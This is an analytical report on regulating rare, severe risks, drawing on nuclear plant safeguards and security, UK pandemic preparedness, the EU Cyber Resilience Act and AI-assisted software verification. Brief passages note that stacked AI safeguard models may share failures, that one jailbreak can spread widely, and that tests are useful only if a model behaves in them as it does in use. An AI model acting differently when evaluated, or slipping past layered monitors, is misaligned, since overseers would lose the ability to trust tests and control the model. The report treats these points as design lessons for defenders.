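Near misses are a good guide when safeguards fail independently. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent a core melt, and each fails one time in a hundred. The chance that all three fail is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

In a million emergencies, exactly two of the three safeguards would fail in about 300 and all three would fail in one, so operators would have plenty of warning that something was wrong.

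In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several safeguards together. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in a hundred, and one in ten of those failures comes from an event that disables all three. The chance of all three failing together is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. The first serious failure may also be the accident itself.

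| Safeguards | Chance that all fail in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, exposed to the same event | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four, all exposed to the same event | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three exposed, plus one that the event cannot reach and that fails one time in ten | About 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely improves the plant's safety, whereas adding a much less reliable one in a different place makes the plant ten times safer.

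Lewis and colleagues did not believe anyone could list every way a common-cause failure might spread through a plant. They recommended concentrating on the events that start such failures, most of which people already know. Their list included fires, earthquakes, floods, tsunamis and acts of violence.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant. The owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators. A few survived, but the tsunami had wrecked the switchgear needed to distribute their power. It also disabled batteries that ran instruments and controls. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days.

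The plant had many generators, but most depended on equipment low enough for the sea to reach. One air-cooled generator and its connections survived at reactors 5 and 6, which were already shut down, and workers used it to keep both reactors cool.

The size of the tsunami had been partly foreseen. In 2008, engineers working for the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company doubted the assumptions and asked for more study instead of building new defences. Better estimates would not have helped as long as TEPCO could treat an alarming one as provisional. A requirement to keep some power and cooling available after any flood could have helped, even if the company's doubts were justified.

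### Equipment for any cause

In March 2012, the NRC required each American plant to be able to keep its fuel cool and protect its containment building after losing all normal and emergency alternating-current power and its usual access to cooling water. The requirement applied regardless of how likely the loss was or what caused it.

In an emergency, plants first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's steam. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site. If the emergency continues, more equipment arrives from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

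A reactor that loses power needs much the same emergency response whether the cause is a flood, a fire or a storm, so a plant can prepare without predicting the cause. After shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat at a rate that engineers can calculate. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat in normal operation still produces about 30 megawatts a few hours later, enough to boil away roughly 12 litres of water a second. The plant can therefore buy a large enough pump in advance. It can also test its plan by timing the work. If the batteries last eight hours and a crew takes five to connect a generator, the plant has three hours to spare.

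The portable equipment helps only if the common cause does not disable it too. When the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule in 2019, its commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed requirement to protect the equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The NRC could still require this protection plant by plant. Without it, a flood larger than a plant was originally designed for may also reach the spare pumps, which would eliminate the benefit in the last row of the table.

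### An attacker chosen in advance

The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues called the omission "deliberate, and proper" because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The NRC instead requires plants to be able to repel its design basis threat. The public version of that threat includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. Mock attackers test each power plant's guards at least once every three years.

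Every nuclear power plant has to withstand the same basic threat, so the regulator does not leave one weakly guarded because it seems an unlikely target. This avoids a problem DHS faced with chemical plants, where a threat score could be wrong as soon as attackers changed targets. Attackers might still choose to attack something other than a nuclear plant.

Regulators must also decide how strong an attack plant guards should be able to repel, which is called the design basis threat. The NRC strengthened this threat after the attacks of September 2001, but did not require guards to defend against a deliberate airliner crash, which it considered the government's job. It later required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of such a crash. A design basis threat therefore depends partly on what a private company can reasonably be expected to do. The number of guards in a security plan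 is a poor measure of safety against a force larger than the one assumed.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed changes to its security rules that it says would reduce the burden on companies where appropriate while still giving reasonable assurance of safety (NRC, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than Three Mile Island did. Owners could also replace their armed response teams with local police. The group welcomes stricter protection against theft for one type of reactor fuel.

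If this account is right, a plant could meet the new standard but be unable to stop an attack that it must be able to stop today. When a requirement does not use probabilities, regulators can weaken it without showing that attacks have become less likely.

### Sorting accidents by frequency

The NRC is also considering a larger role for estimates in reactor design. A May 2025 executive order required it to rewrite its rules, and in July 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.

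NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a presentation for a public meeting, describes a proposed rule that would base the treatment of events that start accidents on how often they occur. Designers would analyse the more frequent events with traditional cautious methods. They could use realistic assumptions for rarer events if they examined the main uncertainties. The rarest would need no analysis unless another regulation required it. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that a separate proposal in September would vary earthquake design requirements according to risk.

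In effect, the July proposal would create risk tiers for accidents. There is a good case for this when the data are good, and engineers have long records of pump failures and power cuts. Three Mile Island also showed that a fixed list of accidents can direct attention to the wrong one.

The case is much weaker for very rare events. Suppose the bottom tier covers events rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, and engineers estimate the frequency of a certain flood at 1 in 200,000. If they could be wrong by a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in a million, so the flood could belong in either of two tiers. In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000, partly because the calculations might have left something out.

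The proposal would require designers to look for *cliff-edge effects*, where a slightly worse event causes a much worse outcome. For example, water might rise just above a wall and flood every generator. But the presentation mentions this check only for the realistic analyses, so a flood in the bottom tier might not be checked. Portable equipment is most valuable for these events because it can work even if somebody has put the flood in the wrong tier.

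### How much carries over to AI

The five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied combine estimates with fixed requirements. In nuclear power, for example, the estimates help engineers find weak points, and the requirements protect people when the estimates are wrong. AI regulators could copy this combination, but general-purpose AI models lack three things that support it in a nuclear plant.

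A nuclear plant has a bounded design, and its reactor cannot release very large amounts of radioactivity unless the fuel melts. The NRC could therefore concentrate its 1975 study on core melts, and analysts could work backwards from that one event. An AI model, by contrast, can contribute to harm by writing malware, advising a criminal or acting on its own, and these harms do not all depend on a single event.

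The physics of a reactor is also well understood, so an engineer can calculate how much heat the fuel will produce tomorrow. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate from a model's weights how it will respond to every new request. They can, however, test a model with thousands of attacks in a day, while engineers cannot melt down thousands of reactors to study the results. Those tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in use.

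A nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates, so the regulator can refuse permission until the owner has answered its questions. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires such a licence for a general-purpose model. A plant also stays in one place, where inspectors can return and order changes, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

A version of the design basis threat could still work for AI, such as the rule suggested earlier that a safeguard must withstand outside experts' attempts to bypass it for a set number of hours. The standard would need frequent updates, because one person can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others, whereas a successful attack on one nuclear plant does not give attackers access to the others.

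The warning about common causes applies more directly to AI. A company may use one AI model to screen requests, a second to check answers and a third to monitor accounts. If each misses one attack in a hundred, only one in a million gets past all three, provided that the models fail independently. They may not if all three come from the same original model, because an attack that gets past one may get past the others. The company should run the same attacks against the whole system and count how many succeed, and at least one of its safeguards should not depend on an AI model.

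## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

Pandemic planners must prepare a whole country for a disease that may not exist yet, which is harder than preparing a nuclear plant for a loss of power from an unknown cause. From 2005 until 2020, the British government ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. When a coronavirus arrived instead, ministers abandoned the national pandemic plan almost immediately.

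The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to obtain documents and testimony, examined these preparations in its first report in July 2024. Its chair, Baroness Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the planning system had failed the public. Her evidence shows that planners concentrated on the wrong disease and also left much of the work for that disease undone.

### A worst case for every risk

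The government assesses national emergencies in a classified document and has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Officials place each risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood bands are now below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These are the chances over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.

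A pandemic can be mild or catastrophic, so officials must choose one scenario before they can score the risk. They use a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version they find plausible after excluding very unlikely extremes. This stops them comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to a 2019 method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). National and local planners base their plans on the chosen scenario, so its details affect what they prepare for and how urgently.

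In the 2014 assessment, pandemic influenza scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which made it a "very high" risk overall. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years. But three events are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the five-year chance runs from 3% to 35%, which covers three of today's five likelihood bands.

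The same briefing put the impact at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying that by the 3% annual chance of a pandemic gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, but this would be too high, because the 3% covers every influenza pandemic and only a very bad one would kill 750,000 people. The 2009 swine flu pandemic, for example, was mild for most people who caught it. An official review of that pandemic had already recorded unease that people might read the worst case as a prediction.

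### 820,000 deaths or 200

Before 2020, the assessments had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an outbreak of a new disease that stayed small. Hallett gives the planning figures, in which "casualties" means people harmed but not killed:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | New disease: deaths | New disease: casualties |
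|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures match a simple calculation in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die. Officials took the figures for a new disease from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe illness caused by a coronavirus. The expert committee that advised them had said another such disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department still based its scenario only on SARS, and so gave a low figure for the severity instead of leaving it blank.

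The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza figures left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 figures for a new disease were based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control it. Such an assumption can move a disease from one end of the grid to the other. If ten infected travellers arrive and contact tracing limits each case to an average of 0.8 further infections, the outbreak ends after about 50 cases. If each case infects an average of 1.5 other people, the twentieth round of infection alone adds more than 33,000 cases.

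Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the planning figure for a new disease. The low rating had affected what the country built. After the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, the health service in England set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. The centres suited the planning scenario well, but nobody had planned how to expand them for a pandemic.

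Hallett rejects the argument, made by several government departments and witnesses, that Covid-19 was too unlikely for anyone to have foreseen. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do, and the World Health Organization had added "Disease X", an unknown future infection, to its research priorities in 2018. She agrees that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. Planners therefore had good reason to put it first, but they were wrong to have no severe scenario for anything else.

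Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. The objection has some force, since four features of a disease with two possible values each would give 16 combinations. But planners need a separate scenario only where the response would differ. An airborne disease requires different protective equipment from one that spreads by touch, whereas a fatality rate of 2% or 2.5% makes little difference to what a hospital buys.

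### A strategy for coping with deaths

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It was for influenza, though officials believed they could adapt it to other diseases. The government expected that nobody could contain a new virus abroad or on arrival in Britain. It planned for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks, and its stated aim was to "cope with" them.

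The strategy included advice on hygiene and staying at home when ill, but people would otherwise carry on as normally as possible. It barely covered mitigation, which slows an epidemic to spread the load on hospitals, and did not mention suppression, which is an attempt to reverse the epidemic's growth. Officials had therefore not worked out when a lockdown might be justified or what it would cost. The Treasury had no plan for one either. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

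Hancock told the inquiry that assuming the virus would spread was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a document he inherited, and he had been health secretary for 18 months without changing it. But his point is sound, because the same assumption could have led to many deaths in an influenza pandemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He believed planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed.

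### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016, officials in London rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test for MERS with a plan to expand its use, a briefing on South Korea's experience, and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the briefing or the quarantine plan.

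Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days rehearsing the response to an imaginary influenza pandemic that had caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough. The exercise began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping it early.

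A ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. It asked for plans covering pandemics with different characteristics, for more radical ways to control transmission, and for consideration of whether non-essential workers should stay at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan. Within months, Hammond warned that the programme lacked resources. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

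Local organisations also learned little from the exercises. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and other public bodies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and it did not hear of Alice until 2022.

### What would have failed in an influenza pandemic

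Asking what would have happened if the virus had been influenza helps to distinguish a wrong scenario from poor delivery:

| Gap in January 2020 | Would it have mattered with influenza? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No plan for a severe disease other than influenza | No | Wrong scenario |
| No mass testing or contact tracing | Probably less, since the influenza plan did not rely on them | Wrong scenario, and actions from Alice left undone |
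| No worked-out way to slow or stop the spread | Yes | The assumption that spread was inevitable |
| Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Yes | A known weakness that nobody fixed |
| A strategy unrevised since 2011 | Yes | Failure to review it |

Testing is the hardest gap to classify. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said the agency had never planned to test or trace on a mass scale. For dangerous new diseases, it considered a few hundred cases "large scale". A better scenario would have exposed this problem, but the department did not need a new risk assessment to act, because it already had a recommendation from Exercise Alice to plan for expanding coronavirus testing.

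The risk rating influenced which disease received a strategy and a national exercise, but even the highest rating did not secure the staff and money to finish the work. American chemical plants had a similar problem in the early years of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), when thousands had a risk tier but no approved security plan.

### What helped regardless of the disease

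Much of what Britain lacked would have helped against many infections. A 2005 review of SARS by the Health Protection Agency found that countries had controlled the disease through contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home, without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them against Covid-19 from January 2020. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, combined rapid testing and quarantine with early travel restrictions.

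These successes do not show that the same measures would work against every disease. Coronaviruses cause SARS, MERS and Covid-19, so South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for a relative of the virus that arrived. Contact tracing also works less well when people infect others before they feel ill. Laboratories, trained staff and spare beds are useful against more diseases, because officials can decide how to use them once they know more about the disease.

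Some British preparations for influenza also proved adaptable. Officials drew on the readiness board's draft law for an influenza pandemic when they prepared the Coronavirus Act 2020. George Osborne, defending his record as chancellor from 2010 to 2016, argued that sound public finances had allowed the government to borrow heavily in the crisis. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, expert witnesses on health inequality, told the inquiry that Britain had entered the pandemic with depleted public services. Both claims can be true, because a government needs both the ability to borrow and hospitals with room for patients, and it can have one without the other.

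A government can justify some general preparation without knowing the precise probability of a pandemic. Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 will cost the British government more than £376 billion. If a pandemic that expensive has a 3% chance each year, a £1 billion annual programme needs to reduce that cost by about 9% to pay for itself. At a 1% chance, it needs to reduce the cost by about 27%. Neither calculation includes the value of lives saved.

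### Preparedness scores

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett cites the UK's ranking on that year's Global Health Security Index, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, as one source of reassurance. She argues that Britain was prepared only to carry out its 2011 strategy, which was mainly a plan for managing casualties.

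One country's failure cannot show whether such scores predict outcomes in general. Comparing many countries is also difficult, because the answer depends on how researchers adjust the death figures for differences in age and recording. In an invented example, 15% of country A's people are over 70, compared with 5% of country B's, and nearly all deaths occur in that age group. Country B also records only one in four of its deaths.

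| | Country A, preparedness score 80 | Country B, preparedness score 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths per million people | 2,000 | 500 |
| Deaths per million after correcting the count | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per million people over 70 | About 13,300 | 40,000 |

The better-prepared country did four times worse in the raw figures, but three times better after adjusting for age and missing deaths. Correcting for age is easy to defend, because a preparedness programme cannot change how old a population is. Correcting for missing deaths is also necessary, but it relies on estimates that may be wrong.

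Whether to adjust for national income and the quality of hospitals is more debatable. If researchers ignore income, they may attribute the benefits of wealth to preparedness. But good hospitals are part of being prepared, so adjusting for them could make a useful preparedness score look worthless. Even from a well-adjusted comparison, researchers could learn little about a pandemic with different characteristics, or about a government that has good plans and doesn't use them.

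### The inquiry's recommendations

Hallett made ten recommendations. In July 2025, the UK Government (2025) reported its progress, including on these:

| Recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Replace reliance on single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios | Planned a review of its method from late 2025 and began work on a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Adopt one UK-wide emergency strategy and reassess it at least every three years | Declined to write a single strategy, calling it "unwieldy", and relied on several plans instead |
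| Put the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in charge of whole-system emergencies | Had the Cabinet Office share the lead with the department responsible for each risk |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Scheduled one for autumn 2025 and planned annual large exercises on various risks from 2026 to 2030 |
| Publish the lessons from exercises | Agreed for the largest exercises, normally within 12 months, with exceptions such as national security |
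| Use outside "red teams" to challenge plans | Planned a pilot for autumn 2025 |

The government has since opened a call for views before a review of the main law on civil emergencies, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (UK Government, 2026).

The commitment to regular exercises is less reassuring because Britain had already held them since 2003. Several had identified the need for contact tracing, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity, but no one had the money and authority to act on the results. Hallett also recommended an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparations. The government agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny.

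The pandemic scenario in a later assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), no longer assumes influenza or any particular route of transmission. But it still assumes that 2.5% of people who fall ill will die and 4% will need hospital care, both within the planning assumptions of the 2011 influenza strategy. In 2026 the government gave a pandemic from an unknown disease the same scores that influenza had in 2014. Planners are now less likely to overlook a coronavirus, but they could still be unprepared for a disease that is much deadlier or mostly affects children.

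### AI in the current register

The 2026 register contains 95 risks, most of them sudden events. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage or makes sudden emergencies worse. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks. It does not score their likelihood or impact, on the grounds that probabilistic methods are less effective for lasting problems that affect whole systems. The AI entry describes how frontier AI could contribute to cyberattacks, fraud and the design of biological weapons. Officials responsible for each sudden risk must also show how chronic risks such as AI affect it.

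The method works reasonably well when AI makes a familiar emergency more likely. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records and working backups whether or not the attackers used AI, and officials can raise the likelihood score as attacks become easier. But the score may respond slowly, because a 6% chance of an attack and a 24% chance fall in the same band.

Scoring events one at a time also makes it harder to see that one AI model could help attackers cause several at once. Hallett criticised the pre-2020 assessments for similarly overlooking links between events, and the 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios. But planners would have to know which emergencies a new model could help cause together. For example, hospitals could expect help from neighbouring areas during a local attack, but not during one that disabled every hospital in the region.

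The register is least suited to an emergency that AI starts. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers such scenarios in a separate AI risk register. The House of Lords Library notes that the likelihood of such a loss of control and the harm it would do are both uncertain.

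Giving AI no score is better than giving it a low one on thin evidence, as the health department did for the impact of new diseases. But without a scenario, planners cannot estimate how many people or services an AI emergency would affect, so they cannot check whether the country could cope. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, offered policymakers a set of possible futures instead of a single worst case. An exercise based on one of them could test practical questions, such as who can order a company to shut down a model and how long that would take, even if nobody knows how likely that future is.

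## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and security by design

Unlike pandemic planners, who cannot redesign a virus, software companies can redesign the products that attackers exploit. Security by design means building a product so that whole classes of attack fail, however likely an attack is estimated to be. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires a limited version of this for nearly every connected product sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027.

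### Duties for lamps as well as firewalls

The Act covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a connection to another device or a network, from phone apps to baby monitors. It leaves out medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules. It also leaves out open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, unless its makers earn money from it.

Cheap products need protection too, because an attacker can use one to attack a more valuable target. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes malware that controlled up to 600,000 cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016, mostly by logging in with factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood companies with traffic, and one attack made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for many Americans. An assessor would probably have rated one of those cameras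 low-risk, because breaking into it seems to harm only one household.

Under the Act, a manufacturer must sell its product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. It must protect data, limit the ways an attacker can get into the product and reduce the damage a successful attack can do. After the sale, it must fix flaws without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, or for as long as the product is expected to be in use if that is shorter. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

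The Act still relies partly on estimates of risk. It defines cybersecurity risk in the standard way and requires products to have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The manufacturer assesses those risks itself and may leave out a product requirement that does not apply, if it explains why. A camera maker that thought nobody would attack its cameras could therefore protect them too little. It would have less room to argue against fixing flaws after the sale, because the duties on handling them apply to every product.

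### Classes that decide who checks

The Act also sorts products into classes, which mainly determine who checks that a product meets the requirements:

| Class | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo-editing apps, connected lamps | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, routers, baby monitors | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or has a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an outside body |
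| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it; otherwise the same as class II |

A product belongs in a higher class if other products depend on it for their security, or if an attacker who controlled it could harm many other products or its users' health and safety. Lawmakers could judge this from what the product does, without estimating how often anyone would attack it.

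Misclassifying a product matters less under the Cyber Resilience Act than when the tier decides whether a duty exists, as with the AI Act's minimal-risk tier. Suppose 100 products turn out to be valuable to attackers, and lawmakers fail to list 30 of them. If unlisted products had no security duties, all 30 could be insecure. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, those 30 must meet the same requirements as listed products, but their manufacturers check compliance themselves. If 70% of these manufacturers comply, 9 of the products will be insecure.

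A drawback of the Cyber Resilience Act is that the maker of a connected lamp has to write a risk assessment, list the lamp's software components and supply updates for years, work that a low risk tier would normally spare it. However, the Act reserves outside checks for the higher-risk classes. It also lets authorities order the withdrawal of a product that complies with every rule but still poses a significant risk.

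If no technical standard exists for a class I product, the manufacturer must go to an outside body for a stricter check. Under the AI Act, by contrast, missing standards led lawmakers to postpone the high-risk duties. The stricter check gives industry a reason to finish the standards, but it could also create a queue like the one for American chemical plants' security plans. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states must aim to have enough approved bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid such a queue.

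### Reports within 24 hours

One set of the Act's duties, in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The platform for sending these notifications is live (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

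The duty to report covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies, so it should produce data about old software as well as new. ENISA must analyse the reports for trends every two years, starting by September 2028. This analysis would help with hazards that are hard to model because data are scarce, but only for attacks that manufacturers notice. Reporting near misses is voluntary, which may be a mistake, because nuclear engineers learned a great deal from them.

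A collection of reports about unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker. National authorities may therefore delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, and if no fix exists, they must limit the details to those who need them. A delay helps keep the flaw secret but leaves defenders in other countries unaware of an attack that may reach them next.

### Products that are also high-risk AI

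Some products, such as a downloadable program that ranks job applicants, fall under both this law and the AI Act. If the program meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its maker declares that it has the necessary level of protection, authorities will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker must still satisfy that article's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The two sets of duties start nine days apart in December 2027, so a firm can prepare for them together.

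The maker's risk assessment has to cover attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data. If an AI product is also classed as "important" or "critical", its maker cannot use the AI Act's self-assessment to avoid a stricter cybersecurity check. But the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote computing only where a product needs it to work. It therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website, which is how many people use the most capable models.

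### Removing a class of flaw

The Act requires secure products but does not prescribe how to write software. One of the best-documented ways to make software safer is to eliminate a whole class of mistakes.

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a person's name, and somebody sends 100 bytes. In an older language such as C, a program that doesn't check the length may write the extra 36 bytes over whatever is stored next to the name. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a memory-safety flaw to take control of the machine. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program normally either fails to compile or stops before it writes in the wrong place.

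Finding and fixing these flaws one at a time helps less than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 100 flaws, its maker fixes 90, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding each of the other 10, there is still an 89% chance that they will find at least one. If the program has no flaws of this class, that chance is zero however many attackers there are and however skilled or well paid they are, so the maker does not need to forecast what they will do.

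In Android, Google's phone operating system, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024). Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the smaller share is not just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

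Google achieved this by writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. This worked because flaws are most common in new code. Code in use for five years had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, because people had found and fixed many of them. If a program starts with 1,000 flaws, gains no more and loses a quarter of the remainder each year, about 237 are left after five years.

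Google also improved its testing and other protections over this period, so the change of language may not explain the whole fall. When it compared the languages directly, it found about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++ and about 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in five million lines, and researchers have had longer to search the older code, but neither point could plausibly explain a difference of several thousandfold.

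Attackers can switch to other methods, such as stealing passwords or exploiting errors in a program's logic, so total harm may fall less than these figures suggest.

### Proofs for old code

Old code is a problem for this approach, because few organisations can afford to rewrite all of it. Formal verification is an alternative in which a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, can show that an existing program never does certain things. It used to be extremely slow, and verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

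Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Trying every possible 10-byte input would take about 38 billion years, even at a million inputs a second, whereas a proof covers them all at once.

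*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory-safety flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

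People don't have to look for mistakes by reading 180 million lines, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. People can therefore rely on the AI's work without trusting the AI, which is rare.

Anyone relying on Claude's proofs does have to trust the statement that Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover other entry points to the same libraries, larger inputs or faults in a real chip. They also do not show that a program gives the right answer,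 so a program that leaked customer records without crashing could pass.

The choice of processor also matters, because most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 Linux program eight days after Anthropic published its results. Both projects verified the finished machine code, so a bug in the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, could not undermine the result.

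*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues that AI could free defenders from racing to fix one flaw after another. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more cautious, although their company is in the same business. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing what a program should do and which assumptions are realistic. That seems right, since "this program treats customers' data properly" is harder to state precisely than "this program never writes outside its own memory".

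### PHP's emergency fixes

Most software is neither proven correct nor designed to be memory-safe, so its users depend on developers fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

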